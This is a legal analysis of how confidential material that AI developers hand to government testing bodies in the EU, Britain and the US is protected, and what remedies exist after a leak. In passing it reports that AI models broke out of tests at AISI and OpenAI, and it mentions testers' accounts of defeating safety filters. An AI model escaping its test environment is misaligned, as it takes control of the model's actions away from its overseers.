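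These exceptions can allow information to be shared widely. For example, if a national authority investigating a recruitment tool built on the developer's model cannot get the information it needs, it can ask the AI Office. The office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days, according to the European Commission's *Article 75*. The authority then has the same duty of secrecy, but security will vary across the EU's 27 member states. In some cases an authority must consult the national authority that supplied the information before disclosing it, but Article 78 does not require anyone to consult the developer.

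The Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, again without the developer's consent, if they have agreed to keep it adequately secret. But the rule covers only "regulatory authorities", and AISI is not a regulator, as British MPs pointed out in November 2026. Neither is CAISI. A developer could therefore argue that the AI Office cannot use this rule to send them the developer's filter document. The Commission might answer that another paragraph of Article 78 preserves its right to exchange information in "cross-border cooperation", a worryingly vague phrase.

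Article 78 also does not expressly forbid the Commission to use what it learns for another purpose, such as deciding which model to buy. The July 2026 amendments introduced such a limit for a different power. The AI Office now supervises many AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and it may use information from those investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission's lawyers could argue that lawmakers would have written the same limit into Article 92 if they had wanted it there. The duty to delete data supports the opposite reading, because it rests on the idea that each piece of data has a purpose. The recital explaining Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, does not help answer the question. It gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities and largely repeats the list of things to protect.

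The AI Act sets a fine of up to 3% of turnover for a developer that refuses access, but none for the Commission if it leaks information. The EU treaty separately requires officials to keep companies' information secret, even after they leave office. An official who breaks that duty can lose their job and part of their pension. Whether the breach is also a crime depends on national law.

The EU rules are strongest on enforcement. To claim damages in Luxembourg, a developer must show that the rule it relies on exists for its benefit. A court should readily accept that Article 78 does, because it explicitly requires protection of companies' trade secrets.

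### Outside experts and rivals' lawyers

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Article 3 of the Implementing Regulation, they must promise to keep the developer's information secret and secure. The Commission must check their security arrangements before appointing them. The treaty's secrecy rule for officials also applies to the experts.

The rules on conflicts of interest look weaker. The Commission must consider an expert's contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. It may look further back, but if it doesn't, an expert whose contract with a competitor ended 13 months ago could pass the check. The developer can object to an expert only for lacking the skill, independence or diligence that the Act requires, so it would have to present poor security as a lack of diligence. If an expert's security fails, the Commission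 can end the appointment, but the Regulation provides no other sanction.

A less obvious risk comes from cases against other companies. Suppose the Commission is deciding whether to fine one developer, and its file includes a rival's filter document that it obtained to compare the two companies' safeguards. The accused developer has a right to defend itself, so it needs to see the evidence. Under Article 8, it can ask for the file once the Commission has sent it preliminary findings. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. But its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, except for the authorities' confidential and internal documents.

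The Commission must know these people's names in advance, and none of them can be an employee of the accused company. They may use the documents only for the case and may show them only to people who have signed the same terms. The Commission can require that they read the documents on its premises. In exceptional cases, it can withhold a document if disclosure would harm the company that supplied it more than it would help the defence.

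Similar arrangements in EU competition cases probably work well for price lists, but a technical expert who has understood the design of a safety filter cannot forget it. The Regulation does not stop that expert from joining the accused company. An expert who does so during the investigation, or within three years after it ends, must tell the Commission and give assurances that they no longer have the documents and will keep the secret. The Regulation sets no penalty for breaking those assurances.

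A developer that volunteers documents for a Commission case against a competitor has weaker grounds to complain if they are disclosed than one compelled to hand them over. The Regulation treats anyone who supplies documents voluntarily as agreeing that the competitor's advisers may see them. A developer that wants to help with such a case might therefore prefer to wait for a formal demand.

### One week to object

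If the Commission decides that it may disclose something a developer has called confidential, Article 9 requires it to warn the developer, which then has one week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection in a decision that gives reasons, but must wait at least another week before disclosing anything. During that wait, the developer can ask the General Court to suspend the decision, as Pilkington did.

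Two weeks is enough only for a developer that has prepared. The Commission can also set deadlines for a developer to mark its secrets, justify each one and supply a version with the secrets removed. It may treat anything the developer fails to mark or justify in time as not confidential.

Article 9 may not cover material the Commission gathers before it opens a formal case. It bans disclosure only of documents obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" under the Regulation. Read literally, that wording leaves out a filter document that the AI Office demanded for an ordinary evaluation. This matters because the Commission can use its powers, including the power to test models, without opening a case, and many evaluations may never lead to one.

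The rule that gives a developer a week to object has no such limit and refers to any information that someone claims is confidential. The Commission could reply that a judge should read the rule in light of its chapter, which sets out safeguards for cases that may end in a fine. The developer seems to have the better argument, since the limit appears in two other paragraphs of the same article and the drafters could easily have repeated it.

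Even if the developer lost that argument, Article 78 would still protect its document, whether or not there was a case. Older case law also gives companies a chance to object before the Commission discloses their documents. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), the Commission had given a chemical company's documents to a smaller competitor that had complained about it. The Court of Justice held that the Commission should first have heard AKZO's objections, made a reasoned decision and given the company time to go to court. Judges would probably expect the same of the AI Office, but a developer would have to rely on a competition case from the 1980s instead of the Commission's own rules for AI.

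### Britain's missing statute

AISI still has no statute of its own. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 17 November 2026) says that AISI cannot compel companies to share models and that changing this would require legislation. A day later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of advanced AI. The main legal barriers to AISI's staff revealing a developer's secrets are therefore their employment terms and the general law of confidence, which the *Ingenious Media* case applied to HMRC.

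Officials elsewhere in the British government can be imprisoned for the same conduct. For example, the CMA might obtain the filter document that AISI already has while investigating a merger between two AI companies. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 makes it a crime to disclose what an authority has learned about a business through such work, with a maximum sentence of two years. The protection lasts as long as the business exists. The CMA can disclose the document for certain purposes, including its own work, criminal proceedings and some requests from foreign authorities, but it must first consider whether disclosure could seriously harm the company and how much of the document it needs to reveal.

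HMRC's law would suit AISI even better. Under the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005, officials may not disclose information that HMRC *holds* in connection with its work, and disclosure is a crime if the information identifies a person or company. The rule covers HMRC's own reports as well as the documents taxpayers send it. An equivalent rule for AISI would cover the testers' account of how they beat the filter, the document that contracts and freedom-of-information exemptions protect least reliably. It would also block most freedom-of-information requests for that account, because British law does not require a public body to release information that another statute forbids it to disclose.

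But a criminal offence may not be enforced. HMRC's statute was in force when David Hartnett briefed The Times about Patrick McKenna, but Hartnett does not appear to have been prosecuted, and McKenna had to bring his own case. An official can also avoid conviction by showing that they reasonably believed the disclosure was lawful. The offence would probably deter an AISI official tempted to sell a document, but it would be less effective against one who talks too freely in what seems a good cause.

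### What the Official Secrets Act covers

Until 1990 it was a crime for a British official to reveal almost any official information without permission, and that would certainly have included a leaked filter document. Parliament thought this offence far too broad and replaced it, in the Official Secrets Act 1989, with offences for particular subjects. These are mainly security and intelligence, defence, international relations and crime, and they do not include companies' secrets.

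Some of what AISI holds would still fall within the Act. The Act would probably cover a report containing intelligence about how a hostile state might use a model. It would also cover information that another government supplied in confidence. As a result, an American developer's test results have more protection at AISI if CAISI sent them than if the developer did, a difference that was probably unintended.

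The offence concerning crime could matter more. It covers information whose disclosure would be likely to result in a crime, if the official had reason to expect that. Instructions for getting past a filter that stops a model from helping hackers seem to fit. The filter's design might fit too, if the official posted it where attackers would find it. An official who passed it to a competitor could argue that this was unlikely to result in a crime, because the competitor only wanted to build a better filter.

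The Act also punishes carelessness. An official who left a document on a train could spend up to three months in prison, but only if the document fell under one of the Act's subjects.

The National Security Act 2023 fills part of the gap by making it an offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, to disclose a trade secret without authority for a foreign power. An AISI official who sold the filter document to a foreign intelligence service would commit this offence, but one who gave it to a private British competitor would not. A cash payment from the competitor could still lead to prosecution for bribery.

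None of these offences gives the developer control over a prosecution. A prosecution under the Official Secrets Act generally needs the consent of the Attorney General, who is a member of the government. It might also involve describing the secret in court, though judges can hear such evidence in private.

### The debate about a statute for AISI

Before the institute changed its name in February 2025, the British government said it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By that summer the government's tone had changed. When asked whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark, a junior minister, replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). A minister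 gave an MP much the same answer in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief.

The argument changed again that summer because AI models broke out of tests at AISI and at OpenAI. In August, eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system but would not rule out legislation. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that speakers at an event in Parliament on 7 September called for a statutory footing for AISI and licences for advanced AI. Later that month, AISI lost its early access for 17 days because of the White House's request to American companies. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised on 12 October, "We will legislate wherever necessary," which does not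 commit the government to legislating for AISI.

People who want a statute disagree about what it should do. The campaign group ControlAI wants AISI to become an independent regulator that enforces safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent technical body without regulatory powers, because becoming a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted adviser. The MPs' committee lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power over model access and weak protection for whistleblowers.

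This debate has been about getting information out of companies, with very little attention to secrecy. None of the ten gaps concerns protecting what developers hand over. That seems a serious omission, because a power to demand models would make AISI less dependent on developers' goodwill and would weaken developers' position both in American courts and against freedom-of-information requests.

A secrecy clause would be a fair exchange for compulsory testing, and Parliament could adapt the wording from the CMA's and HMRC's statutes. The clause could cover everything AISI holds, forbid other departments to use the material for procurement or intelligence work, and give developers a right to damages, which neither of those statutes does. It would also need an exception for officials who report a danger to the right authority, or it would undercut the committee's protections for whistleblowers.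 If ministers wanted to keep testing voluntary, they could pass the secrecy clause on its own. American developers might be more willing to volunteer for testing under it than under a non-binding memorandum.

### A crime without a claim

In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act covers the whole federal workforce, so it applies to CAISI's staff even though CAISI has no statute of its own and has changed its name. A National Security Agency employee who joins a CAISI test has the same duty. The Act forbids them to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information that they learn through their work, unless the law authorises it. Officials who break this rule face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs.

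The Act has gaps even as a criminal law. It applies to employees, so it may miss a British scientist on exchange from AISI and most staff of private contractors. It punishes disclosure but not misuse, so an intelligence agency that lawfully receives CAISI's test results and uses them to plan an operation does not break it. In *United States v. Wallington* (1989), a federal appeals court also read the Act as requiring proof that the official knew the information was confidential. A clear confidentiality label on every page would help prove this.

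An official who sold the filter design would face a heavier charge under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which makes stealing a trade secret for someone else's commercial benefit punishable by up to ten years in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute under either law, and it is part of the government whose employee leaked. Prosecutions under the Trade Secrets Act seem rare, and the developer cannot enforce that Act on its own, as Chrysler discovered.

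Congress has given taxpayers much stronger protection. In January 2024 a judge sentenced Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), to five years in prison for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans to The New York Times and ProPublica. Federal tax law also lets victims of an unlawful disclosure by a government employee sue the United States for $1,000 per disclosure or their actual loss, whichever is greater, plus punitive damages in the worst cases. The investor Kenneth Griffin, whose records were among those stolen, sued under that law. The government disputed whether it was liable for a contractor's actions. The two sides settled in June 2024, and the IRS publicly apologized.

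The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, another American statute, covers misuse that the Trade Secrets Act does not. It encourages companies to tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in power grids, pipelines and similar systems. Officials generally may not use that information for any other purpose without the company's written consent, and it is exempt from freedom-of-information requests. An official who knowingly leaks it can be imprisoned for up to a year. Companies that volunteer information under the Act are doing something close to what a developer does when it explains its safety filter to CAISI. However, the Act expressly gives companies no right to sue over a breach. A developer would therefore want both this law's limits on use and the tax code's right to damages, but material it gives to CAISI for testing currently has neither.

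## Claims against individuals and contractors, treaty claims and compensation from the home state

If a developer cannot successfully sue the testing state, the best defendant is usually the company that received the leaked material. That company is liable under trade-secret law if it knew or should have known about the breach, and it can often afford to pay. Officials and small contractors can also be liable but may not have the money. Investment treaties do not cover the most likely disputes. The closest precedent for compensation from the home state is a 1998 US statute that lets chemical companies claim against their own government when international inspectors leak their secrets, though nobody seems to have used it.

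### The official who leaked

In the running example, an AISI official passes the developer's filter document to a competitor. The developer can sue the official in England for breach of confidence, because working for the Crown gives no personal immunity from such a claim. An American court would first have to decide whether the official, as a foreign official, is immune.

The leading American case is *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010). Mohamed Ali Samantar was Somalia's defence minister and later its prime minister in the 1980s. He then settled in Virginia, where Somalis sued him, alleging that forces under his command had tortured them or killed their relatives. The Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects states and not individual officials, whose immunity depends on older, judge-made rules. Samantar lost under those rules too, and in 2012 the trial judge ordered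 him to pay $21 million.

Under the older rules, foreign officials are generally immune for official acts. The State Department can give the court its view on immunity, which judges take very seriously, and it would probably support immunity for a British official who had followed orders. An official who sold the document for private gain has a much weaker claim to immunity, and Britain might not want to defend that official. But the Supreme Court also warned that some suits against officials are really suits against the state, and the Act still blocks those unless an exception applies.

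This partly makes up for the difficulty of making the Crown pay for an official who acted alone, but few civil servants could pay £7.2 million, the value of the lost lead in the earlier worked example. A Californian court would also need a connection between the official and California. Under *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), knowing that the developer was based there isn't enough.

Officials of the other two testing bodies have more protection. If a CAISI employee leaks something in the course of the job, a federal statute replaces the employee with the United States as defendant, so the developer's claim falls under the Federal Tort Claims Act and its exclusions. EU officials are immune for official acts, even after they leave office, unless the Commission waives their immunity.

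### What a prosecutor has to prove

Two offences in the US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 and one in the UK National Security Act 2023 apply to people who take or disclose trade secrets. Each requires a different state of mind.

| Offence | What the offender must know or intend | Maximum sentence | Does it cover a leak to a private competitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (US) | Intends or knows that the act will benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years | No, unless a foreign government also benefits |
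| Theft of trade secrets (US) | Intends someone other than the owner to profit, and intends or knows that the owner will suffer | 10 years | Yes |
| Obtaining or disclosing trade secrets (UK) | Knows or ought to know that the act is unauthorised, and either knows or ought to know that it is for a foreign power or intends it to benefit one | 14 years | No, unless it is for a foreign power |

The American offences apply to a foreigner acting abroad only if an act furthering the crime took place in the United States. Downloading the filter document from the developer's server in California might be enough, but copying a file already stored in London probably would not be.

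An AISI official who secretly gave the document to a British intelligence agency might commit economic espionage under American law but no trade-secret offence under British law, because only the American Act treats Britain as a foreign government. The Justice Department seems very unlikely to prosecute an ally's official for this. None of the three offences covers an official who accidentally loses a laptop containing the document.

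If the offender is convicted, an American judge can order them to compensate the developer, but the developer can't recover more than the offender's assets are worth.

### Firms that work for the testers

AISI buys some of its evaluation work from outside contractors. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation, for research and evaluations on AI security risks. There seems to be no public information on whether the work involves developers' unreleased models or confidential documents.

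A contractor that leaks a developer's document in England is easier to sue than the department that hired it. The developer can claim for breach of confidence, and the court can grant an ordinary injunction, which is not available against the Crown outside judicial review. The developer may also be able to sue on the contractor's agreement with AISI, because the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term that benefits it if the contract allows this. Government contracts usually exclude such rights, so the developer would need to ask AISI for an exception.

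A supplier may also be unable to pay damages. Rethink Priorities UK counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, and a supplier of that size might not survive a £7.2 million judgment. A developer should ask whether AISI's suppliers carry insurance for leaks. Its contract with the department should also make the department responsible for leaks by suppliers, because under English law whoever hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's wrongs.

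If the developer sues the contractor in the United States, the contractor may argue that it shares the immunity of the state it works for. NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, made this argument after WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued it in 2019. WhatsApp alleged that NSO had used WhatsApp's servers to plant spyware on about 1,400 users' devices. NSO replied that it had acted for foreign governments and should have the same immunity as their officials.

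The Ninth Circuit rejected NSO's claim to immunity in 2021. It held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act contains the only rules on immunity for organisations, and that NSO did not qualify because it was neither a state nor an agency of one, whoever its customers were. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023.

Other courts may disagree. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), the Fourth Circuit gave immunity to an American security firm that had refused to promote a guard because its client, the Saudi government, objected to a woman in the post. Silow's *Bubbles over Barriers* calls the disagreement a "nascent circuit split" and proposes that Congress remove immunity from states and contractors that steal trade secrets by hacking. Even under the Fourth Circuit's rule, a contractor would have to show it was following the state's orders, so one that leaked a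 filter design against AISI's instructions should have no immunity in either court.

### What WhatsApp has won so far

A successful suit can bring little money, as WhatsApp's case against NSO shows. A judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp just over $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages, according to SecurityWeek (2025). The judge then barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users but cut the punitive damages to $4 million, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. This left WhatsApp with a total award of about $4.4 million after six years of litigation.

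NSO has appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). It was still filing arguments in August (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026), and the appeals court does not appear to have ruled.

The injunction has also proved hard to enforce. In 2026 WhatsApp asked Judge Phyllis Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying it had found 23 new accounts with technical signs of NSO's testing. It would not explain in detail how it had found them, because that would help spyware makers avoid detection. Hamilton refused in October, saying WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 to avoid exposing security information.

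An AI developer would face the same choice. To prove that someone leaked or copied its safety filter, it has to show the court how the filter works. Judges can seal documents and restrict who sees them, but the other side's lawyers and experts normally need access. Disclosure is less risky for a developer that has already replaced the filter than for one that still relies on it.

A contractor may also refuse to hand over evidence by claiming that it contains state secrets. NSO argued that Israeli law would make it illegal to produce much of what WhatsApp wanted, including the code for its spyware. It lost that argument, according to Davis Polk, WhatsApp's law firm. American judges weigh such foreign laws against the importance of the evidence, so citing the Official Secrets Act would not automatically excuse a British contractor from producing it.

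Other plaintiffs have done worse against NSO. On 30 September 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a suit by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation. The journalists intend to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

### The competitor who receives the document

The competitor in the running example has no state immunity and can probably pay damages. Whether the developer can sue depends mainly on what the competitor knew.

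Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company is liable if it uses a secret when it knows, or has reason to know, that the secret came from someone who owed the owner a duty of confidence. The UK and EU rules similarly cover a recipient that knew, or ought to have known in the circumstances, that someone had disclosed the secret unlawfully. A competitor that gets an unreleased model's filter design from a government employee, with the developer's name on every page, would find it hard to claim it had no reason to be suspicious.

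The case is harder if the competitor hires a former AISI tester who rebuilds the filter from memory, because the competitor's managers may not know where the design came from. In *Vestergaard Frandsen v Bestnet* (2013), a consultant had used a company's secret test data to develop a rival mosquito net. The UK Supreme Court held that Trine Sig, who had helped to set up the rival business, was not liable for breach of confidence because she did not know about the misuse. She would have been liable if she had deliberately avoided finding out.

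A competitor that starts out innocent loses this defence once the developer puts it on notice. If an injunction would do the competitor disproportionate harm, a British or European judge may then let it pay to keep using the filter, even if the developer never wanted to license it.

American trade-secret law also applies to some conduct abroad. Motorola sued Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had hired three Motorola engineers in Malaysia and obtained thousands of Motorola's confidential files. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit upheld about $407 million in damages under the Act, including damages for sales outside the United States, because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows. A British competitor that sold a model with a stolen filter to American customers would probably face similar liability.

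None of this helps if nobody can identify the recipient or if the recipient is another government, and it helps much less against a newspaper. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because the host had played no part in the recording. The competitor can also argue that it designed its filter independently, which is fairly plausible in AI, where companies often arrive at similar methods within months of each other.

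### Treaties

Investment treaties let a foreign company bring a claim against a government before an arbitration tribunal that is independent of the government's own courts. State immunity does not block the hearing because the state has agreed to arbitrate. International law also holds a state responsible for officials who disobey their instructions, provided they were acting in an official capacity. This rule is better for a developer than the English rule in the Morrisons case.

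But the United States has no investment treaty with Britain or the EU. The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) in 2020 no longer lets American investors bring new claims against Canada. An American developer has treaty rights in South Korea and Singapore, both of which have AI safety institutes. It could try to use a third country's treaty with Britain by holding its British business through a subsidiary there, but it would have to do so well before any dispute. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company when a dispute over cigarette packaging was already foreseeable, and in 2015 a tribunal dismissed its claim as an abuse.

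The treaty case closest to a leak by a testing body concerns seismic data for oil exploration. Geophysical Service Incorporated (GSI), a Canadian company owned by three Americans from the Einarsson family, collected the data off the Canadian coast and licensed it to oil companies. The law required GSI to submit the data to Canadian authorities, which later released it to others. GSI quotes an Alberta judge's finding that the rules had "confiscated the seismic data". The Canadian courts nevertheless held the releases lawful because the oil and gas rules displaced ordinary copyright.

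The Einarssons brought a NAFTA claim in 2019, while the treaty was still in force. *Einarsson v Canada and Data as Asset in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (Lachmann, 2023) describes it as the first such case about data. The Government of Canada's *Theodore David Einarsson, Harold Paul Einarsson and Russell John Einarsson* puts the claim at US$534.4 million and lists it as active. The tribunal heard the case in Calgary in March 2025 but does not appear to have published an award.

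Even a win for the Einarssons might not help an AI developer much, because a treaty protects only investments in the other country. GSI was a Canadian company with Canadian data. Lachmann doubts that the case will settle much about digital businesses that serve a country with few assets there. An American developer that sends AISI a document from San Francisco may have no British investment for a leak to damage.

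Tribunals enforce that requirement. Koch, an American conglomerate, paid about US$30 million for emission allowances at a joint auction before Ontario cancelled its carbon market. In 2024 a tribunal unanimously held that it had no jurisdiction over Koch's claim, according to the Government of Canada's *NAFTA*.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property requires governments to protect secret test data that companies submit to them, but only when the data is submitted for approval to sell medicines or agricultural chemicals made with new substances. A more general rule requires members to give companies a way to protect trade secrets. Only governments can bring a WTO case, and the WTO does not award damages to the companies affected.

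The developer's home state can also take up the developer's complaint through diplomacy, but it doesn't have to. International law normally expects the developer to try the foreign state's courts first. Even then, the home state may have other priorities. The US government, for example, might well decide that good relations with the UK matter more than one company's complaint.

### Chemical inspectors and American companies

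Congress dealt with a similar problem when it prepared to let foreign inspectors into American chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance by visiting ordinary factories as well as military sites. A chemical company may depend on secret processes, and an inspector could come from a country with a competing industry.

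Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may request only the information they need, and may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to chemical weapons. Each inspector signs a secrecy agreement that lasts until five years after they leave the job, and the treaty's own ban on disclosure continues after that. Sensitive plans can stay locked up at the factory.

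Under the OPCW's rules (2019), inspectors may have to change their clothes or leave personal articles outside so that they don't carry away traces of a secret process. Equipment that can't be cleaned well enough may have to stay at the site. Inspectors return information unrelated to the inspection to the inspected state or destroy it under that state's supervision.

If an inspector leaks a company's secret, the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the company almost no recourse. Under its confidentiality annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable for any breach of confidentiality" by its staff. The OPCW's head can discipline the inspector and, in serious cases, waive the inspector's immunity from prosecution or suit. The Preparatory Commission for the OPCW had compensation for losses on its list of tasks, but noted that nobody had made a further proposal.

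Congress filled the gap in 1998 by making the United States pay. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* sets out how a company claims for the taking of its property:

1. The company notifies the State Department at least a year before it files a claim. The department must spend that year seeking redress by diplomacy and any other means it considers appropriate. The year does not count towards the time limit for suing.
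2. The company then sues the United States in the Court of Federal Claims.
3. It must produce enough evidence to support a finding that inspectors divulged or took its information without authorisation. The government then has to disprove the claim.
4. If the company wins, the United States pays and tries to recover the money abroad.

These rules remove several obstacles that a developer would face after a leak by CAISI. The 1998 statute treats anything an inspector does under colour of the treaty as an act of the United States for a public purpose, so the government cannot avoid a takings claim by saying it never authorised the leak. The company can also bring a tort claim without waiting a year, and the government cannot plead sovereign immunity against either claim.

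The shift in the burden of proof is just as valuable, because a company rarely knows what happened to its information after the inspectors left. To decide whether the company has produced enough evidence, the court must consider the information's value and availability, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection.

The company has a separate right to sue foreign companies and individuals that received or used the stolen information. Under another section of the U.S. Code, inspectors who leak it can go to prison for up to five years.

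### How the United States gets its money back

The statute makes it American policy to recover the full amount from abroad. If an inspector leaked information on their government's instructions and that government refuses to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General can sue that government in Washington. The Attorney General can also bring claims before international tribunals and in the courts of the inspector's country.

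The United States also imposes sanctions on an inspector whose leak costs it money. For at least ten years, the inspector cannot get American arms exports, bank loans or landing rights for any private aircraft they own. Companies that knowingly encouraged the leak face the same sanctions. The inspector's spouse and minor children cannot get visas. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak loses American arms sales and most aid for at least five years, though the President can waive this for national security reasons. The United States can suspend the sanctions on anyone who repays it in full.

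Other countries were not required to do the same, and Australia's implementing statute provides that Australia is not liable for what the organisation does or fails to do (Australian Government, 1994).

### A commission without a known case

The treaty also created a commission to settle disputes about confidentiality. It has 20 members, including diplomats, technical experts and lawyers, and the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague acts as its registry. The commission hears disputes between two member states, or between a member state and the organisation's staff (OPCW, 2016). A company would have to persuade its government to bring a case.

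The commission does not appear to have heard a real dispute, although it meets every year and practises on hypothetical cases. In 2024 its members rehearsed conciliation and arbitration so that they would be ready "if called upon", according to the organisation's deputy head (Melono (2024), in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*).

No reported American case seems to have applied the compensation scheme either. The inspectors' precautions may have prevented leaks, sanctions may have deterred them, or companies may not have noticed them. No court has ruled on how much evidence shifts the burden of proof, and no foreign government has had to decide whether to reimburse the United States.

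### What would carry over to AI testing

The argument for making the home state pay is weaker for AISI's tests than for chemical inspections. The United States ratified the treaty behind those inspections and required its companies to admit the inspectors, so it was fair for the public to bear the risk. American developers, by contrast, can choose whether to give AISI their models. If taxpayers covered their losses, developers would have less reason to negotiate a good contract or hold back their most sensitive documents.

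European law makes testing by the AI Office compulsory. Congress never approved that law, so it is unlikely to compensate companies for losses from the testing and would more likely respond with trade measures. Developers also need such compensation less, because they can sue the EU in Luxembourg and the British government in London, whereas the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons accepts no liability for its inspectors.

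Some of the evidence rules would suit AI well. The developer in the running example had only a 60% chance of proving that AISI was the source of the leak. Its chances would be much better if it needed only some initial evidence and the government then had to disprove the claim. But the US government would be paying the claim and the records would be in London, so Britain would have to agree to share them. The test of whether similar technology soon appeared elsewhere would work badly, because that happens in AI without any leak.

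The sanctions would not work for AI testing. A president is unlikely to stop arms sales to Britain for five years over a leaked safety filter, and the threat might only lead AISI to stop testing American models. The inspectors' physical precautions are easier to adapt to AI, because the developer can keep sensitive material on its own servers.

A narrower scheme might still be worthwhile. The US government could compensate developers, up to a fixed limit, for leaks from foreign tests that it had approved in advance. The scheme would cover only documents that the developer had labelled and needed to share. The developer would then have a defendant at home that could not plead immunity, and having approved the test would give the government a fair reason to pay. Britain would have to promise to reimburse the US before the first test, because after a leak it would have a strong reason to dispute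 the bill.

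## Refusing or withdrawing access as a remedy

A developer that no longer trusts AISI can stop sending it models. It can do this without a court order, on the day it learns of a leak. Refusing access cannot recover a document that has already reached a competitor, but the risk of losing access to the next model may keep testers careful if they want it badly enough.

American developers withheld models from foreign testers in three episodes in 2026. Nobody has reported that a leak by a tester was the reason, and in two of the episodes the US government asked or ordered the developers to withhold the models.

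### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports two justifications: concern about technologies essential to national security, and a disagreement over a flaw that might let adversaries get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers, including Americans, to avoid difficulties in complying. The order covered foreign nationals, and a company cannot easily tell which people working for its American customers are foreign.

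Britain asked for an exemption from the White House restrictions. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the White House lifted the restrictions after a few weeks, once Anthropic had agreed to guardrails against abuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities. By 25 July AISI was testing Mythos 5.

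American law lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export particular technology. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. In January 2025 it issued a general rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the next administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The department has previously advised that letting a foreign customer use software on an American server generally does not count as exporting the software. The June order went further by cutting off use of the models altogether.

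Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a shift towards "ad hoc government control". The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of early-access partners. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary. A developer therefore cannot be sure that it will be able to keep a promise to give AISI its next model. Any binding agreement should excuse the developer from sharing anything its home government forbids it to share.

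### Could a tester's leak put the developer in breach of export law?

A leak by AISI would probably not put an American developer in breach of US export rules, provided the developer had permission to send the material and met the conditions of that permission. The rules still apply to controlled technology once it is abroad. If an AISI official gave a controlled document to a British competitor, that could be an unauthorised transfer, and giving it to a French one could be an unauthorised re-export. In both cases the official, not the developer, would have passed on the document.

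Export rules may not cover the filter document. They apply to listed technologies and whatever the Commerce Department adds by order, and a description of a safety filter does not obviously belong on the list. Some technical information about building hacking tools is listed, with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities.

If the document is controlled and the developer sent it without a licence or an applicable exception, the developer broke the rules before the leak, which would only bring the breach to the government's attention. An existing exception covers some exports to agencies of friendly governments, including Britain's, but a developer could not rely on it against an order like the one in June. The government can impose civil penalties for export violations, even for honest mistakes. Criminal penalties require a wilful violation and can reach 20 years in prison.

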